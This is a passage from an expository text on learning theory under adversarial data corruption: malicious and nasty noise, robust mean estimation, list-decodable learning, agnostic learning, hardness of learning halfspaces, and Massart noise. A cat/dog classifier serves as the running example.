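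*Nasty noise*, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, gives the adversary more control:

1. Chance produces a complete sample of $n$ pictures from $D$ with correct labels.
2. The adversary looks at the whole sample and picks the examples to corrupt. Their number is random, with the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ tosses of the coin above, so it is about $\eta n$.
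3. The adversary replaces these examples with any others.

A nasty adversary can therefore remove every picture of a rare breed, while a malicious one can only add misleading pictures to the uncorrupted ones. In a milder version, *nasty classification noise*, the adversary still chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels.

Under malicious noise, the adversary may change the picture as well as the label. This is the only difference from the malicious classification noise of the previous section, but it is enough to prevent the error from falling below some level above zero.

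### Kearns and Li's limit

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the rate of malicious noise is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that needs only two inputs.

Suppose the learner's features distinguish only two kinds of picture. Hairless animals make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all pictures and ordinary animals make up the rest. Two possible targets agree about ordinary animals, but one calls the hairless ones cats and the other calls them dogs. Whenever the coin lets him act, the adversary inserts a hairless animal with the wrong label. The learner then receives three kinds of example:

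| Example | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary animal, correct label | $(1-\eta)(1-\varepsilon)$ |
| Hairless animal, correct label | $(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon$ |
| Hairless animal, wrong label | $\eta$ |

The last two probabilities are equal when $(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon=\eta$, which gives

$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At this noise rate, half the hairless animals are labeled "cat" and half are labeled "dog", whichever target is true. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rate is $1/11$, or about 0.091. The adversary then supplies about 1,000 of 11,000 photographs. About 1,000 of the other 10,000 show hairless animals with the correct label, and the adversary's photographs balance them with the opposite label.

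The data are the same in both cases, so the learner outputs the same rules with the same probabilities. Any fixed rule is wrong about hairless animals under one of the two targets, so its error under that target is at least $\varepsilon$. If the learner achieves an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability 90% under one target, it fails with probability at least 90% under the other. A higher noise rate doesn't help the learner, because the adversary can use the extra turns to insert honest examples.

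This limit is severe compared with the results for random flips, where enough data can make the error as small as one likes. Under malicious noise, guaranteeing less than 1% error requires a noise rate below 0.99%.

ERM comes as close to the limit as the sample size allows. In a sample of $n$ examples, the target conflicts only with the adversary's examples, of which there are about $\eta n$. ERM chooses a rule with at most as many conflicts. Even if all of these conflicts are with honest examples, the rule is wrong on at most $\eta n$ of the $(1-\eta)n$ honest examples, which is a share of

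$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If the class has a finite VC dimension and the sample is large, the rule's error on new pictures is at most slightly above this figure, which is exactly 10% for $\eta=1/11$. Under nasty noise, the rule may also misclassify all the honest examples that the adversary removed, so the bound rises to $2\eta$.

### Rules that toss a coin

Kearns and Li's argument depends on the learner giving one fixed answer for hairless animals. A rule that tosses a coin for each one has an error of $\varepsilon/2$ under both targets, which equals the earlier bound of half the disagreement.

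*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) determined the best achievable errors when rules may be randomized in this way. The table gives them for a noise rate of 10%, omitting a small term that shrinks as the sample grows.

| Corruption | Best fixed rule | Best randomized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | $\eta/(1-\eta)=0.111$ | $\frac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)=0.056$ |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | $2\eta=0.20$ | $\frac32\,\eta=0.15$ |
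| Nasty noise, input distribution known | $2\eta=0.20$ | $\eta=0.10$ |
| Labels only, adversary picks the examples | $2\eta=0.20$ | $\eta=0.10$ |

The earlier example of a breed with evenly split labels explains the last row. If the breed makes up 20% of the pictures, splitting its labels uses up the 10% that the adversary may corrupt. A fixed rule may then mislabel the whole breed, while a coin toss mislabels half of it on average.

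The advantage of randomizing comes from *heavy* inputs, which are individual inputs that appear often. A fixed rule must treat all hairless animals alike if the learner's features make them look identical. But if the learner can tell the photographs apart and no single photograph is common, it can toss a coin for each possible photograph in advance and record the result. Blanc shows that this turns any randomized rule into a fixed one, adding error of at most order $\sqrt{p_{\max}}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most common input. For detailed photographs, a fixed rule can therefore nearly match the results in the right-hand column.

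For malicious noise, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already proved in 1999 that no learner can do better than half of $\eta/(1-\eta)$. With a sample of reasonable size they could reach only six sevenths of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, and they asked whether one could close the gap. Blanc's learner does so. It searches for a randomized rule $h$ that satisfies one condition for every rule $c$ in the class. In slightly simplified form, the condition is

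$$\Pr[\,c(x)=y,\;h(x)\neq y\,]\;\leq\;\tfrac12\,\Pr[\,c(x)\neq y\,],$$

where $(x,y)$ is a random example from the corrupted sample. In words, the examples that $c$ gets right and $h$ gets wrong are at most half as many as the examples that $c$ gets wrong.

The target is one of the rules in the class, so the condition applies to it. The target gets every honest example right, so it conflicts only with the adversary's examples, which make up at most a share $\eta$ of the sample. By the condition, the honest examples that $h$ gets wrong make up at most $\eta/2$ of the sample. Honest examples make up $1-\eta$ of the sample, so the error of $h$ on them is at most $\frac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$. The learner does not know which rule is the target, so it imposes the condition for all of them. It doesn't need to know $\eta$ either.

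To find such a rule, the learner keeps a weighted mixture of rules from the class. In each round it uses ERM, with suitable weights on the examples, to find the rule for which the condition fails most badly, and gives that rule more weight in the mixture. To classify a picture, it usually draws seven rules from the mixture and takes a majority vote. With probability $3/19$ it instead draws one rule and follows it. Some form of voting is necessary, because Blanc also proves that no learner can always reach the optimum by choosing at random among the rules of the class.

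### Why nasty noise costs more

Under nasty noise, the same learner has an error of at most about $\frac32\eta$. Up to $\eta/2$ comes from the uncorrupted examples that remain, as before, and up to $\eta$ from those the adversary removed. Blanc shows that no learner can avoid this error when the input distribution is unknown and the class is rich enough.

His construction works roughly as follows for $\eta=0.1$. Breeds A and B each account for 10% of all pictures, and the other 80% consist of a thousand rare breeds with 0.08% each. Each breed can be either a cat or a dog breed, in any combination. The adversary removes nearly all the pictures of breed A, so that it seems as rare as each of the other thousand, and mislabels the few that are left. The adversary then replaces the removed pictures with mislabeled pictures of breed B.

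About 20% of the learner's pictures now show breed B, with labels split evenly between "cat" and "dog". The learner can only guess at random for that breed, which adds 5 percentage points to its error on clean data. The pictures also include 1,001 rare breeds with consistent labels, but the label for one of these breeds is wrong. The learner cannot tell which, so its best policy is to accept them all. It then misclassifies every picture of breed A, the mislabelled breed, which adds another 10 points.

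If the learner knows how common each breed should be, it can see that breed A has almost vanished from the data. This knowledge lowers the optimal error from 15% to 10%. A large enough collection of uncorrupted, unlabeled pictures can replace a full description of the input distribution. But Blanc has no efficient algorithm for this case, even if the time spent on ERM isn't counted.

### No single best learner

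ERM is optimal among methods that output fixed rules, whether the noise is malicious, nasty or confined to the labels. Blanc proves that no single randomized learner is optimal for every kind of corruption, because the same data can require different answers under different kinds.

Suppose 70% of the examples are ordinary animals with correct labels, 20% are hairless animals labelled "cat", and 10% are hairless animals labelled "dog". Let $q$ be the probability that the learner labels a hairless animal "cat". Two explanations fit these data.

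- **Malicious noise at 10%.** Hairless animals are cats, and the adversary inserted all those labelled "dog". Hairless animals then make up $20/90$, or 22.2%, of the honest pictures. The learner's error is $22.2\%\times(1-q)$, and the optimum for this noise rate is 5.6%, so $q$ must be at least $3/4$.
- **Changed labels at 20%.** Hairless animals are dogs and make up 30% of the pictures, and the adversary relabelled two thirds of them. The learner's error is $30\%\times q$, and the optimum is 20%, so $q$ can be at most $2/3$.

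No value of $q$ meets both requirements. When only labels are corrupt, the learner should call hairless animals cats exactly as often as they are labelled cats. Under malicious noise, it should predict the majority label more often than that label appears. The proof assumes that the learner does not know the noise rate. The rate is 10% in one case and 20% in the other, so knowing it would reveal which explanation is true.

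A company that doesn't know which adversary it faces can still do better than ERM's guarantee. At a noise rate of 10%, the learner designed for malicious noise has an error of at most about 5.6% against a malicious adversary and 15% against the other two. The best guarantees for fixed rules are 11.1% and 20%, respectively. Not knowing the kind of corruption therefore adds at most 5 percentage points to the guaranteed error in this example, and only if the adversary changes just the labels or the company could have known the input distribution.

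### Is nasty noise harder to handle in practice?

The optimal errors for malicious and nasty noise differ by a modest factor, but they are defined without limiting computing time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for efficient algorithms, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The answer depends on whether the algorithm has to work for every input distribution.

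If it does, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. Any efficient learner with error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise at rate $\eta$ can serve as the basis for an efficient learner whose error under nasty noise at the same rate is at most

$$1.01\,\big(\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta\big).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.111$, this is about 0.20, which is nearly as good as with the best fixed rules. A nasty adversary removes and adds examples, while a malicious one only adds them. The main idea is that removing examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution, for instance to one with fewer pictures of breed A, and the learner already works for every distribution.

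This equivalence means that older methods also work against nasty noise. One of them, due to Kearns and Li, makes any efficient learner that needs $m$ clean examples tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order $(\ln m)/m$. As Servedio describes it, the method runs the learner many times, each time on a new sample, and uses fresh examples to select an accurate rule from the results. For $m=1{,}000$, $(\ln m)/m$ is about 0.7%, and at that noise rate roughly one sample in a thousand contains no corrupted examples. After several thousand runs, at least one of the candidate rules has very probably come from a clean sample.

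A nasty adversary sees all the data, so he can coordinate his changes across the part used for training and the part held back for testing. The test results are then no longer independent of the rules being tested. Blanc and colleagues show that this can make the standard selection procedure fail, and they give a more careful one that works.

When the algorithm has to work for only one input distribution, nasty noise can be much harder to handle than malicious noise. Much of cryptography relies on the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they exist, then for any number $r$, however large, there is a class of targets that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but that no efficient algorithm can learn with even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate $\eta/r$.

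The proof hides a secret key in the target. The labels of some inputs give an encoded version of the key, and the labels of the others look random to anyone who lacks it. A malicious adversary cannot remove an honest label for a bit of the encoded key. He can only add the same input with the opposite label, and the learner can see the contradiction and treat that bit as missing. With enough of the other bits, the learner can make a short list of possible keys and test each on the remaining inputs. A nasty adversary can change the bits without leaving a contradiction. The encoding has so few ones that he can turn them all into zeros without exceeding his limit on corruption, and the learner then sees the same string of zeros whatever the key was.

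This construction is artificial, as its inventors acknowledge, and they leave open whether any natural class of targets behaves similarly. They also identify a large family of algorithms for which the gap is small. These algorithms ignore contradictory examples, so their output does not change if someone adds the same picture twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog". A malicious adversary can therefore imitate the replacement of an honest example by adding two examples, a contradictory copy that cancels the honest one and the example he wants. As a result, an efficient algorithm of this type that tolerates malicious noise at 10% yields one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%, with almost the same error.

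### Estimating an average

In classification, a corrupted example can change a rule's count of mistakes by at most one, however strange the example is. An average has no such limit, so one invented insurance claim can change a company's mean claim by any amount.

Statisticians studied this problem long before Valiant's work. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a model, now called *Huber contamination*, in which the data come from the mixture

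$$(1-\eta)\,P+\eta\,N .$$

Here $P$ is the clean distribution and $N$ is any distribution an adversary chooses. This is malicious noise with an adversary who chooses $N$ in advance. As *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) explains, such errors are erratic and hard to model, so the aim is to estimate $P$ without assuming anything about them.

Limiting $\eta$ is not enough to guarantee a good estimate of the mean. Suppose 99% of the recorded claims are for \$1,000 and 1% are for \$10 million. The mean claim is \$100,990 if all of them are genuine, but \$1,000 if somebody invented the large ones. Any estimate is wrong by about \$50,000 or more in one of the two cases, and larger claims in the 1% would widen the gap without limit. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, make the general point that a clean distribution can look exactly like a contaminated version of another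 one whose mean is arbitrarily far away.

*A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) relates the two readings to two branches of statistics. In the study of heavy-tailed data, extreme values are genuine and count towards the mean being estimated. In Huber's model, the goal is to estimate the mean of the uncontaminated distribution.

To choose between them, the company has to restrict the clean data as well. Suppose it knows that the standard deviation of genuine claims is at most $\sigma$. A share $\eta$ of the genuine claims can then lie at most about $\sigma/\sqrt\eta$ above the rest, and can raise the mean by at most about

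$$\eta\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\eta}=\sigma\sqrt\eta .$$

A distribution that puts 99% of its probability on zero and 1% on $10\sigma$ has mean $0.1\sigma$ and standard deviation just under $\sigma$. The same data could come from a distribution that always gives zero, with a fraction $\eta=0.01$ of the data corrupted. Every estimate is therefore off by at least $0.05\sigma$ in one of the two cases. In general, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\sigma\sqrt\eta$, and some methods achieve this order.

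Under stronger assumptions about the clean data, genuine extreme values are rarer, so invented ones are easier to recognise. The table below omits constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the best possible error | For $\eta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| Variance at most $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma\,\eta^{1/2}$ | $0.1\sigma$ |
| Fourth central moment at most $\sigma^4$ | $\sigma\,\eta^{3/4}$ | $0.03\sigma$ |
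| Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma\,\eta$ | $0.01\sigma$ |

For a Gaussian in one dimension, the ordinary median reaches the order in the last row. The adversary shifts it most by putting all his values on one side. If they are all very large, the observed median lies a distance $t$ above the true mean, where $(1-\eta)\,\Phi(t/\sigma)=\frac12$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below $z$. With $\eta=0.01$, $t\approx0.013\sigma$, however large his values are.

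All three restrictions limit how far deleting a small share of the clean data can move the mean. Jacob Steinhardt, Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant made this limit a condition in itself and called it *resilience*. If deleting any share $\eta$ of the clean distribution moves its mean by at most $s$, one can estimate the mean with an error of order $s$ when a share $\eta$ of the data is corrupt.

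Larger samples cannot remove this part of the error. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) considers an adversary who, like a nasty one, may inspect the sample before corrupting it. For data with $d$ coordinates and a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, it gives an error of order

$$\sqrt{\eta}+\sqrt{d/n},$$

and only the second term shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows.

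With many coordinates, the difficulty is largely computational. A typical clean point lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean, so an invented point at that distance does not stand out. With 10,000 coordinates, an adversary who puts 1% of the data at that distance in the same direction moves the average by $\sigma$. The *Tukey median*, which generalises the ordinary median, keeps the error at order $\sigma\eta$ for Gaussian data, but computing it in many dimensions is NP-hard. Polynomial-time methods with errors that do not grow with $d$ appeared only in 2016. For Gaussian data under Huber contamination, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives a fast method with error of order $\sigma\eta$, whereas earlier fast methods had error at least of order $\sigma\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}$.

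The intermediate row of the table shows that a valid assumption may take a lot of computation to exploit. Hopkins and Li note that when the fourth moment is bounded, an error of order $\eta^{3/4}$ is achievable in exponential time, but the polynomial-time methods known in 2019 could not beat $\eta^{1/2}$ without further structure in the data. They give evidence, based on an unproven conjecture about graphs, that existing approaches could not close this gap.

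### When half the data may be corrupt

All these guarantees fail if the adversary controls half of the data. Suppose the clean numbers follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1. The adversary adds an equal quantity of numbers from the same curve, moved a million units to the right. The data then form two clusters of the same shape and size, and the learner cannot tell which one is clean, even though it is given the exact shape of the clean distribution.

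The same happens in classification. At a malicious noise rate of one half, the adversary can supply the examples that the opposite target would have produced. Each kind of picture then has as many "cat" labels as "dog" labels, and Blanc's bound $\frac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ equals one half, the error of random guessing. Under nasty noise with an unknown input distribution, his bound $\frac32\eta$ reaches one half when only a third of the data is corrupt.

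A learner can still output a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This is called *list-decodable learning*, and *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studied it. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest, the adversary can imitate the honest data about $1/\alpha$ times. With $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can create four false clusters that look just like the true one, so the list needs at least five entries.

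In one dimension, a simple argument shows that a short list is also enough. Suppose 20% of the numbers are honest and their standard deviation is at most $\sigma$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least three quarters of the clean distribution lies within $2\sigma$ of its mean. Three quarters of 20% is 15%, so in a large sample the interval of length $4\sigma$ centered on the true mean contains at least 14% of all the numbers, allowing for sampling error. The learner collects non-overlapping intervals of this length that each contain at least 14% of the numbers, until it can find no more. It finds at most seven, since eight would require 112% of the data. The interval around the true mean must overlap one of them, because otherwise the learner could have added it. So the midpoint of at least one collected interval is within $4\sigma$ of the true mean.

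This argument does not give an efficient method in many dimensions, because the learner cannot search through all the possible regions. Charikar and his co-authors gave polynomial-time methods for that case. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart obtained smaller errors for Gaussian data in 2018, and Sushrut Karmalkar, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari extended the approach to linear regression in 2019.

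The corrupted data cannot show which entry on the list is correct. If the false clusters are far from the true one, a single number that the company knows is genuine will usually be enough to identify the correct entry.

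## Agnostic learning: assuming nothing about the noise and promising less

Agnostic learning needs no knowledge of the corruption, whereas every guarantee so far has needed at least a limit on its rate. The annotators may label the pictures in any way, and the learner's rule is still guaranteed to match their labels almost as well as the best rule in a fixed class. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the rule is right about the animals, which again depends on how many labels are wrong.

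### The agnostic guarantee

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie named agnostic learning in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994). They chose "agnostic", whose root means "not known", because the designer of an algorithm may know nothing about the target. They built on a 1992 framework by David Haussler, who had studied how much data such learning needs, but they mainly studied how much computation it needs.

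Let $\mathrm{dis}(h)$ again be the disagreement rate of a rule $h$ with labels from the observed distribution $\tilde P$. An agnostic learner for a class $H$ satisfies

$$\text{for every }\tilde P:\quad \Pr_{\tilde S}\Big[\,\mathrm{dis}(h_{\tilde S})\leq \min_{h\in H}\mathrm{dis}(h)+\varepsilon\,\Big]\;\geq\;1-\delta .$$

Kearns and colleagues call $H$ the *touchstone class* because it sets the standard of comparison. The learner may output a rule outside $H$. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, still measure a learner against the best hypothesis in a given set.

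Agnostic learning avoids the impossibility results because this formula includes neither the target nor the noise process. If two explanations produce the same observed distribution, every rule has the same disagreement rate under both. In the earlier example of a target and its opposite, a learner that outputs "pointed ears mean cat" satisfies the guarantee even if pointed ears really mean dog, which makes the rule wrong about every picture.

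The no-free-lunch theorems do not contradict the guarantee either, because the best rule in the class may be no better than guessing.

### Why ERM achieves it

Suppose the sample is large enough that every rule's disagreement rate on it, $\mathrm{dis}_S$, lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true rate. Let $g$ be the best rule in the class and $h$ the rule that ERM chooses. Then

$$\mathrm{dis}(h)\;\leq\;\mathrm{dis}_S(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\;\leq\;\mathrm{dis}_S(g)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\;\leq\;\mathrm{dis}(g)+\varepsilon .$$

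The middle step holds because no rule has fewer conflicts on the sample than $h$. For a finite class, setting the bound on the flip rate to zero in the earlier formula for symmetric noise gives a sample size that suffices with probability at least $1-\delta$. The 22,000 photographs that the formula gave for the cat rules are therefore enough however the annotators behave.

The rules in an infinite class of VC dimension $d$ produce at most $(em/d)^d$ different labellings of $m\geq d$ inputs. For $d=20$ and $m=10{,}000$ this is about $10^{63}$, out of roughly $10^{3010}$ possible labellings. On a sample, the class therefore behaves like a finite one whose size grows only as a power of $m$, while the probability that a given rule's error on the sample is far from its true error falls exponentially with $m$. A sample size of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

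### The assumptions that remain

The word "agnostic" applies only to the labels. The user still chooses the class of rules, and the guarantee is worthless if the class contains no good rule. If half the labels are "cat" and the class contains only "always cat" and "always dog", the learner may disagree with half the labels and still meet the guarantee.

The examples must also be independent, as Kearns and colleagues explicitly assume. An adversary who reads the whole sample before changing labels violates this assumption. However, Blanc cites a recent proof that such an adversary makes learning no harder than agnostic noise does, up to polynomial factors in data and computing time.

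Finally, the fresh examples that define $\mathrm{dis}$ come from the same distribution as the training examples. The guarantee therefore applies only if the company uses its program on the same kinds of pictures, with the same annotators' labels taken as correct. If the annotators always call one breed of cat "dog", a rule that copies this mistake counts as a success.

### From observed labels to the true animals

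Let $\eta$ be the overall share of wrong labels, $\Pr[\tilde y\neq c(x)]$. When a rule is wrong about an animal, either it conflicts with the observed label or that label is wrong too. So

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;\mathrm{dis}(h)+\eta .$$

This is the triangle inequality, applied to the rule, the annotators and the target. If the class contains the target, its best rule disagrees with at most a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. An agnostic learner then has $\mathrm{dis}(h)\leq\eta+\varepsilon$, and therefore

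$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;2\eta+\varepsilon .$$

If the class lacks the target and its best rule has a clean error of $a$, the bound becomes $a+2\eta+\varepsilon$.

| Share of wrong labels | Disagreement with observed labels, at most | Error on clean labels, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% + ε | 10% + ε |
| 20% | 20% + ε | 40% + ε |
| 50% | 50% + ε | 100% |

With two classes, labelling each picture by a coin toss gives an error of 50%, so the bound is no better than guessing once a quarter of the given labels may be wrong. If half of them may be wrong, the bound guarantees nothing, because the given labels could themselves be coin tosses.

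The 40% in the second row is a worst case. It can arise if the annotators mislabel half the pictures of a breed that makes up 40% of the total, but not if they flip a random 20% of the labels. Knowing that the flips are random improves the guarantee without changing the rule that ERM outputs.

Blanc notes that under agnostic noise, some authors measure a rule's error against the original target and others against the corrupted labels. This makes their results easy to misread. Measured against the corrupted labels, ERM is already optimal, with an error of about $\eta$.

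### One disagreement rate, four explanations

The company can measure the disagreement rate by holding back some labelled photographs, but it can't measure $\eta$ that way. Suppose the rule conflicts with 20% of the held-back labels. At least four explanations fit:

| What the annotators did | Share of labels wrong | Clean error of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes, and the rule is too simple | 0% | 20% |
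| Flipped a random 20% of the labels | 20% | 0% |
| Mislabelled half the pictures of a breed that makes up 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Swapped "cat" and "dog" on a random 80% of the pictures | 80% | 100% |

Without a bound on $\eta$, the learner cannot say which case it is in.

The agnostic guarantee holds without any bound on the fraction of wrong labels, but the company needs such a bound from outside the data to learn anything about the clean error. If it knows that at most 5% of its labels are wrong, a disagreement rate of 20% puts the clean error between 15% and 25%, because the two rates can differ by at most $\eta$. It might get such a bound by paying an expert to check a few hundred randomly chosen labels.

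### The cost in computing time

ERM needs a modest amount of data but can take an enormous amount of computing. Kearns and colleagues show that agnostic learning does not avoid this difficulty if the learner must output a rule from the class. If the observed distribution picks uniformly at random from a list of $m$ labelled pictures, every rule's disagreement rate is a multiple of $1/m$, so a rule within $\varepsilon<1/m$ of the best must match the best. An efficient agnostic learner could therefore solve the ERM problem for any list.

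That problem is NP-hard for rules that call an animal a cat if it has every feature on some list. When the labels were flipped at random, a learner could avoid the problem by using statistics for each feature. But if the learner must output a rule of the same kind, no efficient method can work for every way of labelling unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomized algorithms.

Kearns and colleagues also prove that an efficient agnostic learner for a class would yield an efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error permitted on clean data. No learner can tolerate a higher order of noise, by Kearns and Li's limit, and in 1994 efficient methods reached order $\varepsilon$ only for very simple classes.

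A learner might do better by choosing from a larger class, such as *halfspaces*, or linear rules, which give each feature a weight and answer "cat" if the total exceeds a threshold. The rule "it is a cat if it has pointed ears and no collar" is a halfspace with weight 1 for pointed ears, weight −1 for a collar and a threshold of one half. But *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard to do appreciably better than a constant answer, even when the learner may output any halfspace and is compared only with rules of the "pointed ears and no collar" kind.

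### Halfspaces when the labels may be anything

With clean labels, linear programming finds a good halfspace efficiently. Efficient algorithms also exist when labels are flipped at random at a single rate. Both results are proved without a hardness assumption.

Learning is much harder with arbitrary labels, even if the learner may output any rule it can evaluate quickly. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below $\frac12-1/n^{c}$ on inputs with $n$ features, for any constant $c>0$. This holds even if some halfspace agrees with 99% of the labels, or any other fixed share below 100%.

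The proof depends on an assumption about systems of equations, each of which gives the parity (odd or even) of the sum of $K$ of the $n$ unknown bits. In a large random system, every assignment of the bits satisfies about half of the equations. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a system from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all of them. Gaussian elimination can find an assignment that satisfies every equation if one exists, but it fails when even a few equations are wrong.

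He then converts the equations into labelled examples. A random system gives labels that are close to coin tosses, while a nearly solvable one gives labels that some halfspace almost fits. A learner that beat guessing in the second case could be used to tell the two apart, by training it on half the examples and testing it on the rest. So if the systems are hard to distinguish, no such learner can exist.

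Daniely needs no assumption for one family of algorithms, called *statistical query* (SQ) algorithms. These ask for averages, such as the share of pictures that have pointed ears and the label "cat", and never look at individual examples. The answers they receive are correct to within a stated tolerance. Most known learning algorithms can work this way, but solving systems of equations by elimination cannot.

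Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reaches the same conclusion for all efficient algorithms by assuming instead that problems such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid are hard. Much of modern cryptography relies on such problems being hard. This evidence is stronger because the problems need only be hard in the worst case, whereas Daniely's equations must be hard to distinguish when drawn at random.

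These results come close to the cases known to be easy. According to Daniely, the best known algorithms beat guessing only if some halfspace disagrees with at most about $(\ln n)/n$ of the labels, which is 0.7% with 1,000 features. At that rate, about one in every thousand samples of 1,000 examples agrees entirely with the best halfspace, so a learner can succeed by trying many samples.

### Agnostic learning with Gaussian inputs

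These hardness results allow any distribution of inputs. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, polynomial-time algorithms can find a rule whose disagreement rate is at most a constant multiple of the best halfspace's. But to come within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best rate, a known algorithm takes time $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, and Tiegel proves, again assuming that lattice problems are hard, that the exponent must grow nearly as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

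Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend such results to halfspaces with a threshold of zero, which split Gaussian inputs exactly in half. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a disagreement rate within

$$\frac{1}{(\log d)^{1/2+c}}$$

of the best such halfspace, for any $c>0$. This quantity shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and $c$ close to zero, it is still about 0.27 for a million dimensions, though the theorem concerns growth rates and makes no claim about any particular $d$. The proof assumes the hardness of *Learning With Errors* (LWE), a problem in which someone publishes many linear equations about a secret vector, using remainders modulo a fixed number and adding a small error to each result. The task is to distinguish these results from random numbers.

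### An efficient algorithm for Massart noise

Restricting the labels is another way to make learning easier. Under Massart noise, no picture's flip rate exceeds a bound $\eta<\frac12$. From here on, $\eta$ means this bound, and the overall share of wrong labels, written OPT, may be much smaller. With enough data, ERM gets arbitrarily close to the target, but it may take too long to run. Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether efficient learning was possible even for simple "or" rules. For three decades, nobody knew how to guarantee even 49% error efficiently when $\eta$ was 1%.

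*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a rule disagreeing with at most a fraction $\eta+\varepsilon$ of the observed labels. The proof uses no hardness assumption and holds for every distribution of inputs.

The algorithm minimizes a loss that depends on how far each picture lies from the boundary between "cat" and "dog". For a halfspace with weights $w$, a picture at distance $r$ contributes on average

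$$\big(p_w(x)-\lambda\big)\,r ,$$

where $p_w(x)$ is the probability that the halfspace conflicts with the label of $x$, and $\lambda$ is a number close to $\eta$. With $\lambda$ slightly above $\eta$, the target's contributions are never positive, because its conflicts are exactly the flipped labels. The halfspace that minimizes the loss must therefore also have an average of zero or less.

That halfspace may still be wrong about many pictures near its boundary. But its average loss would be positive if, for every distance from the boundary, it conflicted with more than a fraction $\lambda$ of the labels beyond that distance. So there is some distance beyond which it conflicts with at most a fraction $\lambda$ of the labels. The algorithm accepts the halfspace's answers for the pictures beyond that distance, sets those pictures aside and repeats the procedure on the rest. Its final rule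 is a list of halfspaces, each used only for pictures that the earlier ones left undecided.

The repetition works because Massart noise limits the flip rate of each picture separately, so the limit still holds for the pictures that remain. If only the overall share of wrong labels were limited, the wrong labels could be concentrated among the remaining pictures.

Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their bound becomes $2\eta+\varepsilon$ when one measures error against the target. The Massart condition allows a slightly better conversion. Wherever the rule is wrong, the label is correct with probability at least $1-\eta$ and then conflicts with it, so $\mathrm{dis}(h)\geq(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{err}(h)$ and

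$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;\frac{\eta+\varepsilon}{1-\eta}.$$

For $\eta=0.1$ and a very small $\varepsilon$, this is about 11% instead of 20%.

More recent work needs less data when no picture lies within some distance $\gamma$, the *margin*, of the target's boundary. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) compares its algorithm with an earlier one that needed about $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^3)$ examples, or 80 million for $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) argues that, with a margin, Massart noise is no harder than random flips. Both papers concern the resources needed for learning, and the first still aims for an error of $\eta+\varepsilon$.

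### Can an efficient algorithm do better than η?

The guarantee can be far from the best possible. Suppose annotators flip 10% of the labels on a thousandth of the pictures and make no other mistakes. The target then disagrees with 0.01% of the labels, but the algorithm guarantees only a disagreement rate of about 10%, because the guarantee depends on the highest flip rate, not the average.

Diakonikolas and colleagues already had evidence that this would be hard to improve. They proved that minimizing one convex loss over all the pictures can do no better than guessing, and that using a different convex loss in their own procedure cannot bring the error appreciably below $\eta$. Most practical methods for training linear rules minimize a convex loss, but these results don't rule out improvement by other kinds of algorithms.

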